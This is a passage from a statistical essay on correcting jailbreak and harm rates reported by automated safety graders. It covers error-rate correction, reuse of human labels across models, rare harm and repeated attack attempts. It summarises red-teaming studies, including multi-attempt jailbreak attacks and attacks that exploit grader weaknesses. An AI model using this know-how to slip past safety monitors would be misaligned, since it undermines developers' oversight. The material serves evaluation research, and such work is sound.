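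Both tests concern which answer people prefer, which is often a matter of taste. Harm verdicts are probably easier to predict, as the ρ² of 0.63 for Llama Guard 3 suggests, and newer graders may predict both better. But a developer can't assume that a corrected rate is more precise than a plain average just because the grader scored thousands more responses.

PPI++ avoids this loss because it can give the verdicts less weight. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) under PPI++ and ρ²/(1 − ρ²) under Rogan–Gladen:

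| ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The difference is always exactly one because each label counts once as direct evidence of the true rate, and Rogan–Gladen does not use that evidence. The PPI++ figures hold in large samples, where the estimated weight is close to optimal.

### How good the grader should be

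Arawjo used simulations to test how much of the theoretical gain is achieved in practice. The simulations used 1,000 graded items and varied the number of human labels, the size of the difference between groups and the kind of grader error. For each combination, Arawjo calculated how many labels a human-only study would need to detect the difference as often as the corrected test did.

At a ρ² of 0.4, the labels were worth 1.57 times as much on average, and at least 1.36 times as much in every setting. At 0.6, they were worth about 2.3 times as much. At 0.2, they were worth only 1.06 times as much in the worst setting. Arawjo therefore advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and to either drop a grader that falls below 0.2 or improve it and retest it on separate data.

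Arawjo's kappa thresholds of 0.61 and 0.41 come from ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2. When the grader and people flag the same share of responses, kappa equals ρ, so these values correspond to kappas of 0.63 and 0.45. Percent agreement can't replace kappa because it can be high even when the grader is useless. If 5% of responses are harmful, a grader that flags 5% at random agrees with people on 90.5% of responses but saves no labels.

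The lower threshold is a judgment about when the gain justifies the effort. The correction is still valid below it, and in large samples a ρ² of 0.2 still makes 200 labels worth nearly 250. That gain may be worth having if each label takes a biologist an hour and the grader already exists, but it probably doesn't justify building and checking a new grader.

Adjusting the grader also uses up labels, because the correction can't reuse the ones that shaped it. Suppose an evaluator in the running example spends 50 of the 200 labels on adjusting the prompt, and the grader ends up with the ρ² of 0.57. The other 150 then have an effective sample size of about 317. If the 50 were also drawn at random, they still give a valid estimate on their own. The evaluator can average that estimate with the corrected one, weighting each by its effective sample size, for a combined effective sample size of about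 367.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, meaning each model or attack being compared, so a test of eight models would need at least 240. Researchers should publish ρ² and the effective sample size for each condition, since a grader that saves many labels on one model may save few on another.

### What goes wrong with very few labels

With 20 labels, the estimated PPI++ weight can be far from the best one. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that a sample too small to give a reliable average may also be too small to show how far to trust the grader. They calculated the variance of PPI++ exactly, without assuming a large sample, and confirmed that PPI++ can be worse than using the human labels alone.

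With 20 labels and normally distributed data, the break-even correlation is 0.24, which most safety graders easily exceed. But using the same labels to set the weight and estimate the rate biases the estimate, and Mani and colleagues found that the resulting intervals tended to be too narrow on real datasets.

Cross-fitting removes the bias. The evaluator splits the labels in half, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. Each weight comes from half the labels, so the break-even correlation rises to 1/√(m/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

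In one example, Mani and colleagues considered a range of plausible accuracies for a grader. With 20 labels, the human average, PPI and cross-fitted PPI++ were each the most precise in part of the range. With 50 labels, PPI++ was the most precise throughout. An evaluator with 20 labels therefore needs some outside reason to believe the grader is good.

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) found the problem in data on refusals. They had more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, with human labels marking the refusals. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, estimated the refusal rate, and compared it with the rate in the full data.

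Across all the models together, PPI++ had a lower error than using the human labels alone, but results for single models varied widely. For one model, PPI++ cut the average error by roughly 30%, about as much as doubling the number of labels would. For another, it increased the error by as much as 20%, about the same as discarding 30% of the labels.

Eyre and Madras attribute the bad results to how PPI++ computes its weight, which is the covariance between labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. If the grader gives nearly every response the same verdict, the divisor is small, and a chance error in the covariance becomes a large error in the weight. The two models had similar best weights, but the variance of the verdicts was twice as large for the one on which PPI++ did well. This is a problem for testing safe models, because a good grader flags almost none of their responses.

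Their main remedy, ridge regression, adds a positive number to the divisor, which pulls the weight towards zero. They choose the number by cross-validation on the labelled sample. A second version replaces the straight-line weight with an S-shaped curve that converts the grader's score into a probability. For the model on which PPI++ had done 20% worse than the human labels alone, both versions did about 10% better. In further tests on scientific datasets, the gains over human labels were largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became the same as PPI++. The curve version sometimes did worse than human labels when the labelled sample was nearly as large as the unlabelled one, unless the researchers scaled the curve down.

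A simpler protection is to fix the weight before labelling, using an earlier test or a cautious guess. The estimate is then unbiased at any sample size, and the weight adds no noise. In the running example with only 20 labels, a fixed weight of 0.5 makes them worth about 41, compared with 46 for the best possible weight. A weight of 0.5 beats using the human labels alone as long as the best weight is above 0.25. At a true rate of 5%, the best weight for this grader is about 0.31, and a weight of 0.5 makes the 20 labels worth about 24, compared with 27 for the best weight. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the best weight at the same rate would be about 0.22, and a weight of 0.5 would make the 20 labels worth only about 18.

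## Whether error rates measured on one set of responses hold on another

An evaluator who has paid for 200 labels on one model's responses would like to reuse them for the next model. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this but prediction-powered inference does not. They are right if a grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across sets of responses, but the evidence suggests that they often change.

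### When only the true rate changes

Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's chance of flagging a response depends only on whether the response is truly harmful. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same even if harm is far more common in one set of responses than in the other. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that evaluators usually run the same grader with the same prompt on both sets. The true rate of harm will often differ between the sets, because people label one set in advance, often one built to study the grader's mistakes, while new responses keep arriving.

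PPI subtracts the grader's mean error, which changes with the true rate even when q0 and q1 stay the same. The table applies the running example's 200 labels, which come from a model with a true rate of 25%, to new models on which the grader's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9.

| New model's true rate | Raw rate | Rogan–Gladen, old labels | PPI, old labels | PPI++, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
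| 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 39% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% | 69% | 56% |

Rogan–Gladen gives the right rate every time. PPI++ does worst because it pulls the estimate towards the old model's rate of 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. They held the graded set's true rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%.

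### Fresh labels for each model

This comparison gives PPI labels it was not designed for. With labels on a random sample of each new model's responses, PPI is unbiased at any sample size, as Chen and colleagues prove. This holds even if the true rate and the grader's error rates differ from those of an earlier model.

Rogan–Gladen therefore has an advantage only when the evaluator reuses labels, and Fiedler proves that PPI++ cannot reuse them any more cheaply. Suppose the labels come from model C and the evaluator wants the rate for model A. The PPI++ formula becomes

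θ̂_A = Ȳ_C + λ·(F̄_A − F̄_C),

where Ȳ_C is the share of C's labelled responses that people call harmful, and F̄ is the share of each model's responses that the grader flags. If the grader's error rates are the same on both models, their expected raw rates differ by J times the difference in their true rates. The estimate is then right on average only if λ is 1/J, which is the Rogan–Gladen weight.

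In the running example, if a new model also has a true rate of 25%, Rogan–Gladen with the 200 old labels gives an interval of plus or minus 5.8 points, and PPI++ with 100 fresh labels gives plus or minus 5.7. Reuse therefore saves the evaluator about 100 labels per model, but it requires assuming that the error rates have not changed.

### When the error rates change too

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a response, its style or the type of prompt could affect a grader differently on different datasets. Fiedler works out the cost. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus their values on the old one. In large samples, the bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate with old error rates is

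[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J,

where θ is the new model's true rate and J comes from the old labels. With a J of 0.8, the division makes the mismatch a quarter larger. With a J of 0.2, it makes it five times larger.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the same result for comparisons between an old and a new version of an AI agent. Grader errors shrink the true difference between the versions. Correcting with the old version's error rates reverses this, but it also magnifies the part of the gap caused by differences in the grader's error rates between versions. Suppose the old version has a true rate of 25%, and the grader's false-positive rate is 10% on the old version and 14% on the new one, with a sensitivity of 90% on both.

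| New model's true rate | True difference, in points | Difference in raw rates | Difference after correcting with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −20 | −12.2 | −15.3 |
| 25% | 0 | +3.0 | +3.8 |
| 45% | +20 | +18.2 | +22.8 |

The correction helps in the first row and makes the comparison worse in the other two. Comparing two close models is riskiest, because almost all of the measured difference may come from the grader.

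A shared correction also can't remove a false finding. When the same error rates are used to correct both models' results, the false-positive rate cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The standard error from the graded responses is also divided by J, so the ratio of the two, which determines significance, barely changes.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one.

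In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma 3, and the 95% interval for the difference, 0.13 to 0.46, excluded zero. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
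| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong answer much worse, putting Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when the true figure was 77%. The bias formula predicts an error of about −46 points from the change in error rates alone, which is most of the gap. With the same total number of labels, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

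The same reversal occurred with the other grader. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction also produced a confident, false lead for Qwen with both graders.

These are weak graders judging exam answers, and a J of 0.09 is far below what a good safety grader achieves. Li found a similar problem with 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using software tests as the reference. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the comparison's error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from noise in the estimated rates, which the correction also divides by J.

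Graders accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent, even on the same task. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, J fell steadily as capability rose. Nobody has shown this for harm grading, but if it holds there too, labels on responses from last year's models would be least reliable for the newest models.

### One classifier on several sets

Several teams have checked the HarmBench classifier, a safety grader, against human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested it and three small general-purpose models on 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set, and treated the majority vote of three annotators as the correct label for each response. The published precision, sensitivity and accuracy imply that about 270 responses (45%) were harmful. The rest of the table can be calculated from the same figures.

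| Grader | Raw rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 16% | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 13% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 1% | 0.05 |

The measured attack success rate on the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The three general-purpose models are small and old, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

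The classifier's own error rates vary between sets of responses. On the 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, it caught 56% of harmful responses, compared with 97% elsewhere, and falsely flagged 0.6% of harmless ones, compared with 16%. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports a false-positive rate of 26.8%, largely because its test set included 100 harmless examples that the classifier often flagged.

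Applying the error rates from Gao's set to Wan and colleagues' raw rate of 3.2% would give a corrected rate of about −16%, while the true rate was 4.6%. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the teams' different definitions of harm rather than from the classifier, but error rates measured against one definition still can't correct a rate that uses another.

Gao recommends publishing the raw rate multiplied by precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier on this set, where it lowers the rate from 53% to 44%. But precision changes with the true rate. At a true rate of 5%, this classifier's precision would fall from 84% to about 24%. Gao notes that the method also fails for graders that miss a lot of harm.

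### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest human check of safety graders under attack. The team put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five types of attack, ranging from repeated plain requests to automated searches for wording that works. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 ("partial compliance") and above counting as harmful. The team then compared four graders, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with these labels.

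The main comparison covered 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that accuracy on balanced classes is a simple transformation of J. Here J is twice the accuracy minus one, so it was −0.10 on the first model's responses and 0.16 on the second's.

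Schwinn and colleagues conclude that graders perform little better than chance in adversarial testing, but the way they chose the responses doesn't support so broad a claim. They first ran another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and had people label only the responses it flagged. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all of them fail, so labelling unflagged responses would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. But graders get obvious refusals right, and with those excluded, the only harmless responses left were ones that the first grader had wrongly flagged.

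In the running example, the first grader flagged 450 harmful and 150 harmless responses. Suppose a second grader flags 90% of those 450 and 80% of those 150. On these responses, its J is 0.10 and its balanced accuracy is 55%, much like the figures in the study. Suppose it also flags half of the 50 harmful responses that the first grader missed, and none of the other 1,350 harmless responses. Over all 2,000 responses, however, its sensitivity is 86%, its false-positive rate is 8% and its J is 0.78.

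The study therefore shows that graders are bad at double-checking one another's positive verdicts. It does not measure their overall accuracy and cannot show how much harm the first grader missed. Differences between models and attacks are also harder to interpret, because the filter may have let through different kinds of harmless response in each case.

The paper's description of its data also has two percentages swapped. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but by those counts 22% were harmful and 78% harmless. The counts fit the paper's remark that there were fewer responses at each higher harm score. The paper calls the sample "relatively balanced", but nearly four in five of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

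This strengthens one of the paper's conclusions. Schwinn and colleagues multiply each attack's success rate by the grader's precision, and for one model the attack with the highest raw rate has the lowest corrected rate. An attack that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first flagged response will collect false alarms, and flagged responses are the right ones to check for this problem.

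### Differences between attacks, prompts and models

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, looked at Garak, a widely used program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. They graded about 23,000 responses from three models twice, once with Garak's default graders, which mostly match fixed patterns, and once with Grok 4.1. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those categories.

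Disagreement between graders doesn't show which one is wrong, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 as a reference. One of them had labelled 200 of the responses, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of those labels. Measured against GPT-5.2, the default graders' accuracy ranged from 2% in one attack category to 100% in another, and Grok 4.1's ranged from about 60% to 100%. An error rate averaged over all the attacks would be badly wrong for many of them.

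Erez and colleagues also set the width of each error bar to one minus the grader's accuracy in that attack category, and use the same width for all three tested models. They report that the uncertainty depends on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model, which would let evaluators reuse one set of error bars for every model. This result follows from how they defined the widths, so it is not evidence that the grader's errors are the same on each model.

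Other studies suggest that the tested model does matter. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, compared graders' verdicts with people's on responses from five models. One grader, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with people much less on DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on the others. Writing style is one possible reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) translated responses to violent and criminal requests into five languages. Each of six graders gave matching safety verdicts across the languages only 85% to 97% of the time. The study had no human labels, and machine translation may have changed some meanings, but a grader that reacts to wording will probably grade models with different writing styles differently.

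There is also evidence that error rates are stable across models. Timm and colleagues found false-positive rates of 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on the other three models they checked. The grader missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. If the 246 successful attacks were split about evenly between those two models, the 1.7-point difference has an interval of roughly −9 to +12 points, so the sample is too small to rule out a difference large enough to affect a ranking.

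*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked its grader separately in each of four experimental conditions, using 250 human labels. Replacing the grader's verdicts with human ones, weighted to represent all the responses in each condition, would move the attack success rates by +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 points, without changing any of the main orderings. The conclusions held because the effects were large. The shifts in two of the conditions differ by more than ten points, so a five-point effect might not have held.

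### Comparing two models or two attacks

Maple and colleagues defend their jailbreak benchmark by saying that it grades each model relative to a fixed reference, which should remove part of the error the grader makes on all of them. The design is reasonable, but it removes only the errors that the models share. Even with shared errors, the grader's measured error rates give a J of 0.46, so the grader would show less than half of any true difference between models.

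A grader's errors can also differ between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then measured how often different follow-up prompts led them to make things up. The automatic grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompt conditions. With only 48 responses in each condition, that spread could be partly chance.

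Crayton then checked the comparison directly on 300 matched pairs of responses. Under the grader's labels, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. Under the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The grader overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Because the reference labels came from another language model, this result shows how errors can distort a comparison but doesn't measure how far the grader was from human judgment.

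Separate labels for each model or attack avoid this bias but cost precision. Take the two models with equal true rates of 25% and false-positive rates of 10% and 14%, with 2,000 responses from each:

| Labels | Expected difference (truth is 0) | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 old labels from the first model, Rogan–Gladen for both | +3.8 | ±3.6 |
| 100 fresh labels from each, PPI++ | 0 | ±8.5 |
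| 200 fresh labels from each, PPI++ | 0 | ±6.1 |

The shared correction gives the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true difference about half the time. Estimates from separate labels are centred on the true difference, though their interval is wide.

Very small separate samples are of little use. In a second comparison, Crayton estimated separate error rates from 48 responses per prompt and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the matched responses directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

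That result also shows the value of labelling both models' responses to the same requests. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, whichever model receives them, and matching removes this shared variation from the difference. Matching also reduces how much the grader can help. Li shows that if the grader's error rates are equal on both models and its errors on the two responses are unrelated, the gain from using it is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the models' outcomes on the same request. In the running example, unlimited grader verdicts make each label as informative as 2.3 labels without the grader when estimating one rate. With an r of 0.5, each labelled pair would be only as informative as about 1.7 pairs without the grader. In Li's coding data, the grader narrowed the interval for a comparison by just 5% at 80 labelled tasks.

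### Checking whether J has moved

An evaluator who still wants to reuse old labels should first have people label a small random sample of the new model's responses, and compare J on the two samples. Fiedler recommends publishing the difference with a confidence interval. If the two samples are independent, its standard error is the square root of

q1(1 − q1)/m1 + q0(1 − q0)/m0,

added up over the old and the new sample.

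Checking whether a grader's error rates still hold requires new responses. Some monitoring systems regularly rerun the grader on a fixed set of labelled responses. Li points out that this detects changes in the grader but not errors caused by a new model's way of writing.

Suppose people label 100 of the new model's responses and call 25 harmful. The grader catches 20 of the 25 and correctly passes 60 of the 75 harmless ones, so its J is 0.60, down from 0.80. The interval for the change runs from about −0.40 to just above zero, so the check narrowly fails to detect the drop. If the new error rates are right, reusing the old ones would overstate the true rate of harmful responses by about six points. A clear change in J is a good reason to discard the old labels, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that they still apply. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the interval for the change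 in J included zero under both graders, and the shared correction still gave a confident false result.

J can also stay the same while both error rates change. If a grader becomes more likely to flag any response, its sensitivity might rise by five points and its specificity fall by five. J is then unchanged, but by the bias formula, reusing the old correction gives a rate that is too high by 0.05/J, or about six points in the running example, whatever the true rate. Something close to this happened in Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a clear difference, and accepted a slightly smaller share of Qwen's correct answers than of Gemma 3's. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

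The evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well. When harm is rare, specificity matters more and is also easier to check.

Running a second grader on both sets of responses can give early warning, without human labels, that error rates have changed. If the two graders disagree much more often on the new responses, at least one of them has probably changed its behaviour. Continued agreement is only weak evidence that error rates have held, because Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their graders were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

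If the check shows that the error rates have changed, the evaluator doesn't need to collect more labels. The 100 fresh labels are a random sample of the new model's responses, so the evaluator can use them in PPI++ without the old ones.

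## When real harm is rare or each request is attempted many times

Fresh random labels work well when a sizable share of the responses are harmful. If only one response in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 100 will usually contain no harmful responses, and the published rate will depend mostly on the grader's false positives. The rate also depends mostly on false positives when a test makes many attempts at each request and counts a single flag as a success, because each attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

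### Low rates

Suppose a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 grades 100,000 of its responses. This grader is much better than the one in the running example.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

The grader flags 1,089 responses, or 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate of harm. Only 8% of the flagged responses are actually harmful. Halving the true rate would lower the flagged rate only from 1.09% to 1.04%, so progress would be hard to see.

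Correcting the measured rate requires a very precise estimate of the grader's false-positive rate. By the rule of three, bounding the false-positive rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples labeled harmless with no false flags, and even that bound is as large as the rate of harm the evaluator wants to measure. This grader would falsely flag about 30 of the 3,000, or 1%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then (1.09% − 1.00%)/0.89, or about 0.1%. With 33 false flags instead of 30, the estimate would be negative.

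With 3,000 harmless labels, the corrected interval therefore runs from 0 to about 0.5%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. Even with unlimited grader verdicts, excluding zero would take about 48,000 harmless labels.

An upper bound is still possible. False flags can only add to the raw rate, so p is at least θ·q1, and

θ ≤ p/q1.

Here the true rate is at most 1.09%/0.9, or 1.2%. The evaluator must be able to defend the sensitivity used in this bound but does not need to estimate specificity.

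People can do better by reading the responses directly. The table compares three ways to use 3,000 labels, assuming each sample contains about the expected number of harmful responses.

| Use of the 3,000 labels | 95% interval (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| Harmless responses only, then Rogan–Gladen | 0 to 0.5% |
| A random sample, without the grader | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 700 flagged and 2,300 unflagged responses | 0.07% to 0.31% |

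Reading flagged responses raises the lower end of the estimated range for the harm rate, because people confirm real cases among them. It does little to lower the upper end, because even if people find no harm in 2,300 unflagged responses, the grader could still have missed harm in almost 0.2% of all responses.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists argued publicly about this problem in 2020. In early April, a team led by Eran Bendavid tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the test's errors and the make-up of the sample, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases, and it implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected.

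The team had measured the test's specificity on 401 samples known to be free of antibodies, two of which tested positive. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, which includes the survey's raw rate of 1.5%, so all 50 positives could have been false. The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that nobody believed the county had no infections, "but the data are consistent with zero."

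Without the demographic adjustment, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1.2%. Nearly three quarters of its variance comes from the 401 specificity samples, so testing the whole county would have reduced the standard error only from 0.49 to 0.42 percentage points. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) simulated surveys with these sample sizes and rates and found that the usual delta-method and bootstrap intervals, nominally 95%, were too narrow and covered the true value only about 90% of the time.

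*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) used a Bayesian model like the one Flor and colleagues tested, treating the infection rate, specificity and sensitivity as unknown. Among the combinations that fit the data, the infection rate was near zero when specificity was near 98.5%, and up to about 2% when specificity was close to 100%. The 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) reran the model on the same data and got a lower bound of 0.09%, a difference small enough to be simulation noise.

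Bendavid's team then revised their preprint to pool 13 specificity studies, which had 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. If the false-positive rate was the same in all of them, it was about 0.5%, well below 1.5%, so many of the 50 positives had to be real. The published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), uses 14 specificity studies and reports an infection rate of 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%), or 2.8% after weighting for demographics.

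The next dispute was over whether pooling the studies was justified. In the revised preprint's data, seven studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%. This split would be very unlikely if every study had the same false positive rate. Gelman and Carpenter therefore let specificity and sensitivity vary between studies, and treated the survey's own values as new draws from the same distributions.

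With weak assumptions about how much they varied, the interval ran from 0 to 16%. The upper end was so high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, so the test might have missed most infections. Assuming more moderate variation narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data fit both the team's claims and a rate near zero.

Some of the survey's authors, including Bendavid, reached a similar view of the early data in a later paper with Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020). *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* built an interval that is valid at any sample size, and with 371 specificity samples it included zero. The only interval that excluded zero was calculated on a logarithmic scale, so it could never reach zero, whatever the data.

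Evaluators of language models should be at least as cautious about pooling, because the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate varied much more between sets of responses than the antibody test's did between studies. But evaluators can also avoid the problem more easily, by having people read the flagged responses. Gelman and Carpenter suggested an equivalent check for antibodies, which was to retest the people who had tested positive.

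### OpenAI's estimates of rare conversations

Developers publish rates far lower than 1.5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thoughts or plans, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, the user rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

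OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives. It did not publish the detector's sensitivity, specificity or precision, or intervals for the rates. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and clinicians rated more than 1,800 of the models' responses, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Those ratings measure how well the models answered, not whether the detector found the right conversations.

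When harm is rare, a detector's false-positive rate can be no higher than roughly the share of items it flags, because at worst every flag is false. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* made this worst-case assumption about positive results in Slovakia's mass testing programme and took the limit from the county with the lowest positive rate. If OpenAI's 0.01% is the share of messages its detector flagged, the detector's false-positive rate on messages is at most about 0.01%.

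That specificity is excellent, but it leaves precision unknown. A false-positive rate of 0.005% would make about half of the flags false, and ruling out that rate would take about 60,000 messages labeled harmless, with none of them wrongly flagged. Reading a few hundred flagged messages would be enough to estimate precision and would take far less work.

The rates for users are harder to interpret because one user sends many messages. Suppose the detector falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, and OpenAI counts a user as soon as it flags any of their messages. About 0.05% of users who send 50 messages a week would then have a false flag. If all 800 million users sent that many, 400,000 would have a false flag, which is most of the published 560,000. The error rate here is invented, but the example shows how counting by user multiplies a tiny error rate.

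### Counting a request as broken after any of K attempts

Jailbreak tests often count the same way. They try each request up to K times and count it as broken if the grader flags any response.

Let f be the grader's false-positive rate. Suppose the model never gives a harmful response, and the grader's errors on different attempts are independent. The chance of no flag in one attempt is 1 − f, and in K attempts it is (1 − f)^K. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

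1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Attempts per request (K) | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90 | 60% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |

With a false-positive rate of 1% and 90 attempts per request, the evaluator would report a 60% attack success rate for a perfectly safe model. The running example's grader, with a false-positive rate of 10%, would report 65% after only ten attempts. Keeping false successes below 5% at 90 attempts requires a false-positive rate below 0.057%. To confirm a rate that low, the grader would have to make no errors on about 5,300 responses that humans labeled harmless.

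*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to real successes. A model that gives a harmful response in 1% of attempts has a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 90 attempts. If a perfect grader scored that model, its published attack success rate would be the same as that of a perfectly safe model scored by a grader with a 1% false-positive rate.

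The formula overestimates the share of requests with at least one false flag if the grader's errors cluster on certain requests. Suppose f averages 1%, but is 10% on one request in ten and zero on the rest. After 90 attempts at each request, about 10% of requests would have a false flag, whereas the formula gives 60%. For a given average f, differences between requests always lower this share. But if an attack uses the grader's scores to choose its next attempt, it may increasingly produce responses that the grader gets wrong, and f may then be higher than on the labelled sample.

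Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated attempts on an old model, Llama 2-7B, with 50 harmful requests and no jailbreak. With one response per request, all three of their grading methods reported a rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request they reported:

| Grading method | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
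| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

The rates of 0% and 100% from refusal phrases are compatible. With no flags in 50 single responses, the flagging rate could still be up to about 6% per response, and at a rate of 5%, over 99% of requests would be flagged at least once in 100 attempts. Some of the responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Qwen3 judged 50% of the requests broken, only four more than the 21 the person counted. If it missed none of those 21 and its errors were independent, its false-positive rate was about 0.15% per response. Nguyen and colleagues call the manual check informal and subjective, so the check can't establish the grader's accuracy, but it suggests that repeated attempts uncovered real failures as well as false ones.

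### How two attacks can swap rank

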